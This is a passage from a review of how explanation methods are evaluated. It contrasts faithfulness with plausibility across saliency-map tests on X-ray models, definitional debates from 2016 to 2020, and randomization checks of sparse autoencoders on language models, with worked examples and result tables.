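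A related limit is that a saliency map explains only one prediction at a time. The paper describes an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by looking for a hospital's tag. If she inspects only X-rays without the tag, even a perfectly faithful map cannot highlight the tag. Whether she finds the fault depends on which X-rays she chooses, and a randomization test does not measure that.

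Someone using these maps could also see a fault where there is none. The team trained one network that used a tag to estimate age from hand X-rays and another that did not, then compared their maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map marking only the tag. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81 for the network that used the tag and 0.61 for the one that did not. The gradient scored 0.65 and 0.56. On these X-rays, Guided Backpropagation was the best of the four methods at marking the tag when the network used it, but also the most likely to mark it when the network did not, as expected of a method that partly copies the picture. All four methods did poorly when the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag.

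*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a computational measure of how well different kinds of explanation can reveal unknown cues. It takes a more hopeful view of such cues, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective. But people may not notice a difference between explanations that a program can detect.

### Saliency maps of chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where a disease is. Two groups tested how well this works, but neither measured whether the maps changed a doctor's diagnosis. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied eight saliency methods to networks that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

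The localization test measures plausibility because it compares the saliency maps with regions marked as abnormal on the X-rays. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the marked region | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier markings, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
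| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

For pneumonia, only XRAI did better than the average marking, which depends on neither the network nor the patient. Arun's team also scored maps from networks with random weights. On the pneumonia X-rays, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps matched the marked regions about as well when the network was random as when it was trained, and SmoothGrad maps matched them better when it was random. A good match is therefore poor evidence that a map reflects what the network learned.

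The weight randomization test checks a necessary condition for faithfulness. XRAI failed it on both datasets, although it was the best at localization. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both, while the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax. These results nearly reverse those of the original sanity checks, possibly because of the threshold for passing. A method passed if randomizing the whole network changed its map more than switching to a different patient's X-ray normally does. Chest X-rays look much alike, so if a method copies the image, its maps differ little between patients and the threshold is easy to exceed, whereas noisy gradient maps already differ so much between patients that their threshold is hard to exceed. Guided Backpropagation may also have passed because the test randomized the lower layers, which it does depend on.

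A third test checked whether two networks of the same design, trained separately, produce similar maps. XRAI did best here too, with SSIM scores of 0.643 and 0.836. The test measures stability, which is neither faithfulness nor plausibility. A method that hardly responds to the weights will give similar maps for both networks, so XRAI may have done well for the same reason that it failed the randomization test. And if the two networks compute their answers differently, faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not be the same across models. Their headline result, that every method failed at least one test, therefore comes from tests whose requirements partly conflict.

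*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists marked the reference regions, and a second group marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. The best combination, Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network, overlapped with the reference regions 26.6% less than the second group did. Its highest-scoring point fell inside them 29.4% less often. The gap was widest for small, scattered or irregular findings.

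These are again measures of plausibility. Harvard Medical School's account of the study, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, explains that heatmaps are supposed to help doctors see whether a model uses the same areas of an image as they do. A mismatch can come from either the model or the map, and Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. The network recognized support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very reliably, but Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The map may have been too coarse for a thin tube, or the network may have used something else in the picture, in which case a faithful map should miss the device.

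Clinicians' opinions are no better a guide to faithfulness. Arun's team cites a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". A plausible map is enough for that purpose even if it depends little on the model. But in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of all the techniques they saw. One complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

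### When a rough explanation helps

An explanation can improve a decision without being fully faithful. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers learn how a classifier separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then edit new reviews to lower the classifier's confidence in its original answer. A control group trained without explanations.

One classifier was a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight. Participants who had seen the weights during training lowered the model's confidence more than the control group did. The other classifier was BERT, which reads words in context. Popular methods that explain one BERT prediction at a time gave participants no advantage over the control group. A list of word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help.

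Such a list is a crude account of BERT's computation because it has to give "clean" the same weight in "very clean" and "not clean", which BERT can treat differently. But someone editing an unfamiliar review needs rules that hold for most reviews, and an accurate explanation of one earlier review may not provide any. A computational test of faithfulness would penalize the list for its errors about BERT and could not show that it helps people edit, which researchers found through an experiment with a control group.

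There is also some evidence of benefit in medicine. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* describes a tuberculosis study in which 10 of 13 physicians (77%) diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately with visual explanations than without. If each physician had been equally likely to improve or get worse, ten or more would have improved about 5% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. The model's predictions could also account for the gain if physicians in the comparison condition didn't see them. Arun's team cites another study in which saliency maps gave clinicians no improvement beyond what the predictions alone provided.

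Whether an unfaithful explanation helps or harms can depend on the task. The third explanation of the bail model reproduced 98.2% of the model's predictions, so a lawyer could have relied on it to forecast the model's decision about a client. But its rules hid the one fact that made almost every student reject the model, which a court would need to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

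## How faithfulness and plausibility entered the definition of interpretability

By 2016, some researchers had written that an explanation has to match the model as well as make sense to a person. But they had no agreed definition of interpretability, and few of them tested the two requirements separately. The randomization experiments and later tests gave them concrete reasons to test each one separately.

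### Definitions in 2016 and 2017

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and set two main requirements for an explanation. It must be understandable to its audience, and it must have local fidelity, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. They did not require complete faithfulness, because that is often impossible without a full description of the model.

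LIME chooses an explanation g from a family G of simple models, such as linear ones:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model and πₓ gives more weight to inputs close to x. L measures how badly g reproduces the model's outputs on those inputs, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

Suppose a model scores a film review by adding 0.5 if the review contains "dull", 0.3 for "slow" and 0.1 for "long". LIME compares the eight versions of the review made by keeping or removing each of these words, weights them equally, and adds a penalty of 0.005 for each word in the explanation. L is the mean squared error of the best linear fit.

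| Words in the explanation | L | Ω | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.0250 | 0.005 | 0.0300 |
| dull, slow | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.0125 |
| dull, slow, long | 0 | 0.015 | 0.0150 |

The second explanation scores better, although it leaves out a word that the model uses. For text, LIME limits the number of words instead of adding a penalty for each word, but the effect is similar.

Ribeiro's team tested the two requirements separately. To test faithfulness, they trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features LIME should find. LIME found more than 90% of them. The team then showed 27 graduate students a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten students trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so part of the change may have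 come from seeing the same pictures a second time.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no single meaning. One group of meanings concerns transparency, or how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure, for example because they can prove that training always reaches the same solution. A linear model with thousands of features can be algorithmically transparent without being simulatable.

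The other group is post-hoc explanations, which provide information about a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton put saliency maps in this group and warned that moving a single pixel might produce a very different map. He also described a game-playing program whose explanations came from a second model, trained to imitate what human players had said about their own moves. These explanations might sound plausible without describing the program's decisions. Still, Lipton did not require every explanation to show how a model works, since a diagnostic system could help a doctor just by pointing to similar past cases.

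Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand. Taken literally, this definition does not require the presentation to be true of the model. They criticized researchers for relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation:

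| Level | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing a real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Participants choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and its explanation |
| Functionally grounded | None | Researchers compare how sparse different models are, once human experiments have shown that sparse models are easier to understand |

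The levels differ in realism and cost, but tests at the same level can measure different properties. Asking people to choose the better of two explanations measures plausibility. Asking them to predict the model's output, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because the right answer depends on the model.

Randomization tests need no human participants, so they would belong to Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally grounded level, but they don't fit it well. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted human experiments to show first that a proxy, such as sparsity, was a good one. People cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it depends on the model's weights, so their ratings could not validate a randomization test.

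Researchers also debated these questions at workshops held at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Lipton's paper appeared at one in New York in June 2016. *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) lists economist Susan Athey and computer scientist Rich Caruana among the invited speakers. The next year, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* listed "quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability" first among its topics. Been Kim, Doshi-Velez's co-author, was on the panel, according to ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017).

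NIPS held two events on interpretability in 2017. The programme for the *Interpretable Machine Learning* symposium listed plans for a debate on foundational questions and a challenge to create new benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Patrice Simard and Caruana were the debaters (NIPS, 2017), and Lipton joined a separate NIPS panel (2017). The organizers of the other event, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), wrote that the theoretical foundations of interpretability had yet to be investigated and that the methods still had to prove useful in practice. Kim gave the first invited talk at that event.

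The developers of the tests belonged to the same community. Kindermans and colleagues presented input invariance at a NIPS workshop that year. Their team included Adebayo, who later led the work on randomization tests, and Hooker, who later led the work on ROAR.

### Herman's warning about human ratings

Before Adebayo and colleagues published their tests, Herman (2017) argued in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that human evaluation could make explanations less faithful. She distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Under this definition, simplifying an explanation to make it easier to understand counts as persuasion.

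Her argument starts from studies that found people understand and trust models more when the models match their expectations. If researchers judge explanation methods by human ratings, a method can score higher by matching expectations that are wrong. Researchers publish and build on the methods with the best results, so the field can drift towards what people already believe without anyone intending it.

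Herman proposed two remedies. One is to produce the descriptive explanation first and simplify it in a separate step, for example by fitting a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cutting it to 10. Researchers can then measure how much accuracy the cut costs. The other is to include the user's expectations explicitly in the formula that the explanation minimizes, through the term

C · Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − y_expl(xᵢ))²

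where y_user is what the user expects, y_expl is what the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts her own judgement.

For example, a model gives a loan applicant a 0.9 probability of default, but the user expects 0.3. If the explanation minimizes its squared distance from the model's value plus C times its squared distance from the user's, it predicts (0.9 + 0.3C)/(1 + C). This is 0.9 when C is 0, 0.7 when C is 0.5 and 0.6 when C is 1. Anyone who knows C can work out how far the explanation has moved towards the user's expectation. Selecting explanations by human ratings may cause a similar shift, but nobody knows its size.

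Herman did not test any of this and presented the bias as a possibility. The randomization experiments then provided real cases of plausible maps that did not depend on the model as they should. For example, Guided Backpropagation produced sharp, convincing maps that stayed the same when the network's last layer was randomized.

Herman described a slightly different problem: she expected explanations to lose faithfulness in exchange for being simpler or more familiar. Guided Backpropagation is no simpler than the gradient, since both give every pixel a score. Its maps are convincing largely because they copy part of the picture. The experiments did not test whether human ratings had influenced which methods became popular. Springenberg and colleagues did promote Guided Backpropagation for its image quality, which fits Herman's account, but this is only one case.

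Human evaluation can also expose an unfaithful method if the task has a right answer. Selvaraju's team asked workers which object a map was meant to explain, and the workers answered correctly less often with Guided Backpropagation maps than with the less attractive DeconvNet maps.

### Separate definitions for separate properties

Definitions from 2019 separately require that an explanation match the model. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge an interpretation by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy to a human audience. Predictive accuracy concerns the model's own predictions, and descriptive accuracy is close to faithfulness.

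Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate fidelity from "persuasibility". They define persuasibility as usefulness to people but also treat it as a measure of people's satisfaction. The bail experiment shows why usefulness and satisfaction should be kept separate, since the explanation people trusted most hid the model's use of race and gender. They also consider explanations built into a model, such as attention, to be fully faithful, which the experiments on attention weights had called into question.

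In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) built on Herman's distinction and defined faithfulness and plausibility as many researchers now use the terms. They complained that many papers confused the two or did not say which they were evaluating. Such confusion could be dangerous if, for example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction.

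"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) concludes that faithfulness should be evaluated without human judgements of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with passages that people have marked as important is a similar mistake, because it measures what the model should have used rather than what it did use. An explanation must also account for wrong predictions.

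In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) demonstrated this problem with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose exact calculation is known. The classifier's explanations scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which tests whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marked object. Wang and Wang then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that the pixel added the same large amount to every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell to 0%, even though the explanations were still correct.

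The example is somewhat artificial because the corner pixel raises every class's score equally and so never affects which class the model predicts. The new explanation is faithful to each class's score but reveals little about why the model predicted one class rather than another. The example still shows that the Pointing Game can penalize a correct account of the calculation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out using people's performance on a task as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. If the model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user who always accepts its answer is right 80% of the time, but a user who reverses it whenever punctuation is highlighted is right every time. The highlights improve the user's accuracy without showing what the model used to reach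 its answers. They could even pass a forward simulation test, because a user who already knows the right answers could use them to predict every output.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. They did not necessarily endorse them, and each one can fail.

| Assumption | Evidence against a method | Tests that rely on it | When it fails |
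|---|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | It explains two such models differently | Networks trained to copy another's outputs with different attention | Different calculations give the same output |
| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | It gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs | Constant shifts and slight alterations of the input | The model switches between features on nearby inputs |
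| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent | Removing the highest-ranked parts does not change the output | Removal tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Two words are each sufficient, or matter only together |

The weight randomization test relies on a different part of the first assumption, that two models must reason differently if they make different predictions. A faithful method should therefore not explain them in the same way. This is safer than assuming that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, because a model is a fixed calculation, and different outputs for the same input must come from different calculations.

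Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive to keep finding counterexamples to method after method. They argued that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it is bound to differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks, or for some inputs, even if it fails elsewhere.

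Their argument that strict faithfulness is impossible goes too far, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. The statement "A small increase in this pixel raises the score" explains almost nothing about how a network works, but it can be exactly right. The proposal to judge faithfulness by model and task is more convincing. In the tests on object detectors, for example, the results depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. Judging single explanations is harder, since Tomsett and colleagues found that removal tests ranked methods inconsistently across images.

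### Why plausibility should not be the goal

In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that explanation systems should not aim for plausibility at all. People explain things to teach, assign blame or justify themselves, among other reasons. Someone who asks a model for an explanation wants to understand its decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. A system that aims to persuade therefore has a goal that conflicts with the user's. When the model is wrong, a convincing explanation works like a lie, so they regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem.

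They also argue that faithfulness alone is not enough. Their main example is a text classifier in which a selector highlights some words and passes only those words to a predictor, which makes the decision. Many researchers consider the highlights faithful by construction because the predictor receives no other input.

But the selector may already have made the decision. In one of their examples, the writer of a film review mentions Iran and is disappointed that the film was so short. The selector treats "Iran" as a sign of a negative review but passes on only "disappointed", because it was trained to imitate the words people give as reasons. The predictor then does rely on "disappointed", but the highlights omit "Iran", the word that determined the selector's decision. The selector could also encode its decision in the position of the highlights, regardless of which words are highlighted.

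To test whether this second problem was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg gave another classifier only the positions of the highlighted words. The classifier reached 69% accuracy for one system trained on film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing, but did no better than chance for the same system on reports of clinical trials. They point out that such results don't prove that the predictor uses the positions, since highlights might, for instance, tend to fall in different places in positive and negative reviews.

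Their solution is to consider what people take an explanation to mean. A reader may assume the highlighted words are a summary made before the decision, or evidence collected after it. An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if it is causally accurate and the system works the way the reader assumes. In their alternative design, the model first decides from the full text. The selector then finds words that lead the model to the same decision by themselves, and the system checks that they do. This guarantees that the words support the decision, but not that they were the only or main reason for it.

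*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between evidence from a model and a person's interpretation of it. Attention weights are evidence, and the claim that they show how much each word mattered is an interpretation. The weights are numbers in the network, so faithfulness depends on whether the claim about them is true.

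### Three things an explanation can be faithful to

"Faithful" can refer to the model's internal computation, to its input-output behaviour, or to the process that generated the data. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real because doctors had treated these patients more aggressively. An explanation that says "asthma lowers the risk" could therefore mean several things:

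| Object | Meaning of "asthma lowers the risk" | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | The model uses the asthma entry to lower its score | Comparison with a known mechanism; changes to attention weights or single layers |
| Input-output behaviour | The predicted risk falls if asthma is added to a patient's record | Removal without retraining; agreement with the model's outputs; forward simulation |
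| Process that generated the data | Patients with asthma died less often, or asthma itself protected them | ROAR; label randomization; comparison with experts' markings |

Two models can agree on every possible input but compute their outputs differently. The formulas x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) both return the larger of two numbers. For the input (3, 1), the first adds 2 to x₂, while the second adds nothing to x₁. An explanation of their behaviour should be the same for both, but an explanation of their internal steps should differ. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that models with the same outputs for all inputs must get the same explanation. This requirement suits explanations of behaviour but rules out a full account of the computation.

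Randomizing all of a network's weights changes both its computation and its behaviour, so an explanation method that fails this test can be wrong about either. The constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues leaves the network's response to a picture unchanged, so it mainly tests explanations of behaviour.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, so its results reflect the data more than the original model. Label randomization tests whether a map depends on the link between pictures and labels. Experts' markings are relevant to the data only if the experts are right about which signs indicate the disease.

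None of these tests can show that asthma protects patients. A model trained to predict deaths learns associations. Lipton suggests treating causal readings of it as hypotheses to test by experiment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might lose the treatment that had kept their risk low. An explanation that correctly described the model would help doctors notice this danger, provided they did not read it as medical advice.

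### Where the positions disagree

Jacovi and Goldberg, along with Rizzo and colleagues, consider faithfulness necessary. People need explanations because they do not know how the model works, so they usually cannot recognize a false one. A defendant who relies on a false explanation to dispute a decision will argue against a reason that played no part in the decision. The more convincing the explanation, the less likely anyone is to look for the real reason. Rizzo's team considers plausibility important but not necessary.

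This position has to allow for rough explanations that are useful, such as the word weights that helped people influence BERT's output. BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by construction, but that was also not enough for users, who often could not tell from them which class the model had chosen.

The alternative is to judge explanations by their usefulness, since a complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but hardly anyone could use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a model, for instance because nobody can list every way it might be unsafe or unfair. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an explanation helps them find errors or reduce discrimination.

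The imaginary system that highlights punctuation is the main problem for this view. It improves decisions only while punctuation coincides with the model's errors, and users cannot know when that will stop. An explanation that helps with one task also may not help with another. Someone who judges explanations by usefulness therefore has to test them on each important task, including cases where the model is wrong, and must not count trust as a benefit in itself.

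Others see a trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity. A person can take in only a small part of what a large network does, so every usable explanation has to leave something out. Ribeiro and colleagues include this trade-off in LIME's formula and note that the format of an explanation also limits what it can express. For example, a list of important regions cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

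But this trade-off can only justify leaving details out of an explanation, not making false statements. Guided Backpropagation's maps are as detailed as the gradient's, so simplification cannot explain why the method fails to distinguish between classes.

Rudin responds to the trade-off by arguing for models that are interpretable by design instead of explanations added afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes reviews for regularly blurring these two approaches. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing.

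On a stricter view, researchers should not call a method faithful unless they can verify that it is. Every general test relies on assumptions that sometimes fail, and nobody has a complete, independent account of a large network's reasoning to compare explanations with. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) therefore focuses less on definitions than Lipton or Doshi-Velez and Kim did, and more on how researchers test their claims. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

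There is good reason to distrust the general claim that a method is faithful, but researchers can verify narrower claims. They can check a gradient by changing a pixel slightly and running the model again, and they can check LIME on a classifier when they already know which features it uses. Neither check shows that the same method will correctly explain a different network.

Many of these disagreements shrink once each side says what an explanation should describe and who will use it. The sides still disagree about whether to accept an explanation that improves decisions but describes the model wrongly. A doctor who wants only a better diagnosis might accept such an explanation if trials show that it helps. A defendant who wants to know why a model classified him as dangerous could not, because he asked for an accurate description of the model.

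They also differ over whether faithfulness should be a matter of degree. A graded measure would let researchers compare imperfect methods, but a high average can hide a serious error, as it did in the bail experiment. A faithfulness measure for a court would have to count the omission of race and gender separately, even if it rarely changed a prediction.

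## The same tests applied to language models

People explain language models using features, which researchers extract from a model's internal numbers, and the reasons a model writes itself. Both can be as convincing as a sharp heatmap. Researchers have tested the features by randomizing either the model or the tool that extracts them. Written reasons need a different test, because a model with random weights cannot write a coherent sentence.

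### Features and their scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations, the numbers passed between the model's layers, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary by training to reproduce the activations with few directions at a time. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction together with its strength at each point in a text, and they hope that each feature stands for a concept the model uses.

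In symbols, the activations x at one token (a word or piece of a word) become

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a direction, each z says how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Most of the z values are zero. The SAE's encoder computes the z values from x, and its decoder stores the directions.

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many to name by hand, so researchers automate both the descriptions and the scoring. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "terms for measurements". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the score reflects how often the predictions are right. This resembles forward simulation, except that the judge predicts the feature's activity instead of the model's output. A description can therefore get a perfect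 score even if the feature has no effect on the model's output.

### Randomizing the model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, cite the saliency-map sanity checks as their model. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several altered versions of each model:

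| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | All weights, or all except the embeddings, which represent tokens at the model's input and output; each set of new weights keeps the mean and variance of the old |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Noise control | The numbers that represent each token, drawn afresh every time it appears; the weights stay trained |

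The scores cover 100 features per SAE. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher than the randomized ones.

The noise control suggests why random models do so well. In the other versions, a given word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so even random layers respond to it consistently. Suppose that a token's activations are 2d₁ + d₂. A layer that multiplies them by a random matrix W produces

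W(2d₁ + d₂) = 2 · Wd₁ + Wd₂

The directions are new, but the strengths 2 and 1 are the same. An SAE trained on the new activations may recover them, and a description such as "active on the word bank" will be correct. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments with artificial data and word vectors, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this sparse structure or add to it. They leave open which of these effects explains their main result. Gradient times input had a similar problem, because the shape of the picture was still visible after the weights were randomized.

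Trained and randomized models did differ in how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's share of the feature's activity. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It tended to stay low in the randomized models, so most features there responded to one or a few tokens. But high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control also had high entropy.

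In the original weight test, Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same picture. Heap's team instead trained a new SAE for every version of the model and compared the scores, which can be equal even if the features have nothing in common. The result shows that a researcher cannot tell from a high score whether training produced the feature. It does not show that the features are false, because two correct explanations of two different networks could both score 100%. The team accepts that an SAE might faithfully describe the simple things a random network does. An earlier title of the paper was "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the current title identifies the problem more precisely as one with the metrics.

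Other methods and settings do separate trained from random models. Heap's team cites a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The team suggests that language is unusual because its concepts are rare and line up with particular words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a language model's raw activations, without an SAE. In randomly initialized versions of three models, its unsupervised search yielded one candidate from 600 attempts, and that candidate responded to unrelated words, including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

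### Randomizing the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. This tests whether a good score shows that the SAE found what the model learned, while Heap's experiment tests whether it shows that the model learned something. A feature for the word "bank" in an untrained network doesn't support the claim that the network learned something, but it may still describe that network accurately.

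The team used three partly random SAEs as baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each feature responds to, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

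They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Besides automatic scoring, they used sparse probing, which picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. It then measures how accurately that feature classifies the texts. The third test, causal editing, swaps feature strengths between two tokens. Swapping some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

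The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline matched them on all three. The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
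|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. Across all models and layers, with three training runs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Competitive" therefore describes the baselines better than "match". With only three runs, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons does not prove equality.

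The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point u can be written as 0.8u + 0.6v, where v is any direction at right angles to u. If training turns v towards a real feature of the model, the cosine with that feature reaches about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given feature's exact direction, but it can learn a good approximation. Requiring a cosine of 0.95 to the starting point limits the match to about 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. Both fell less than one might expect, so the criticism of the benchmarks still partly holds.

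The interpretability result needs a similar qualification. The automatic score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE, which scored 0.88, has a fully trained encoder, so the SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer control. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still uncomfortably high for features that respond to random projections of the activations, but it is far from matching the trained SAE.

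The causal editing score has a misleading scale. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to that. At layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the fully trained ones, so their similar scores may mean only that none of them could edit much.

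The random directions do best on sparse probing. The team convincingly explains that with 73,728 features to choose from, a few will separate the texts by chance, so a good result for the best feature reflects the dictionary's size as much as its quality. With five features per concept instead of one, the trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder grew from about 0.03 to 0.05.

Korznikov's team describes the work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE types reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, so good reconstruction is also poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

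### Whether the benchmarks can measure the difference

A 0.03 gap in score means little if repeating the evaluation changes the score by that much. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined this problem in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level. This is about 3.93 × s, where s is the standard deviation over the five runs.

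| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Gap between trained SAE and baseline in Korznikov's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | 0.01 |

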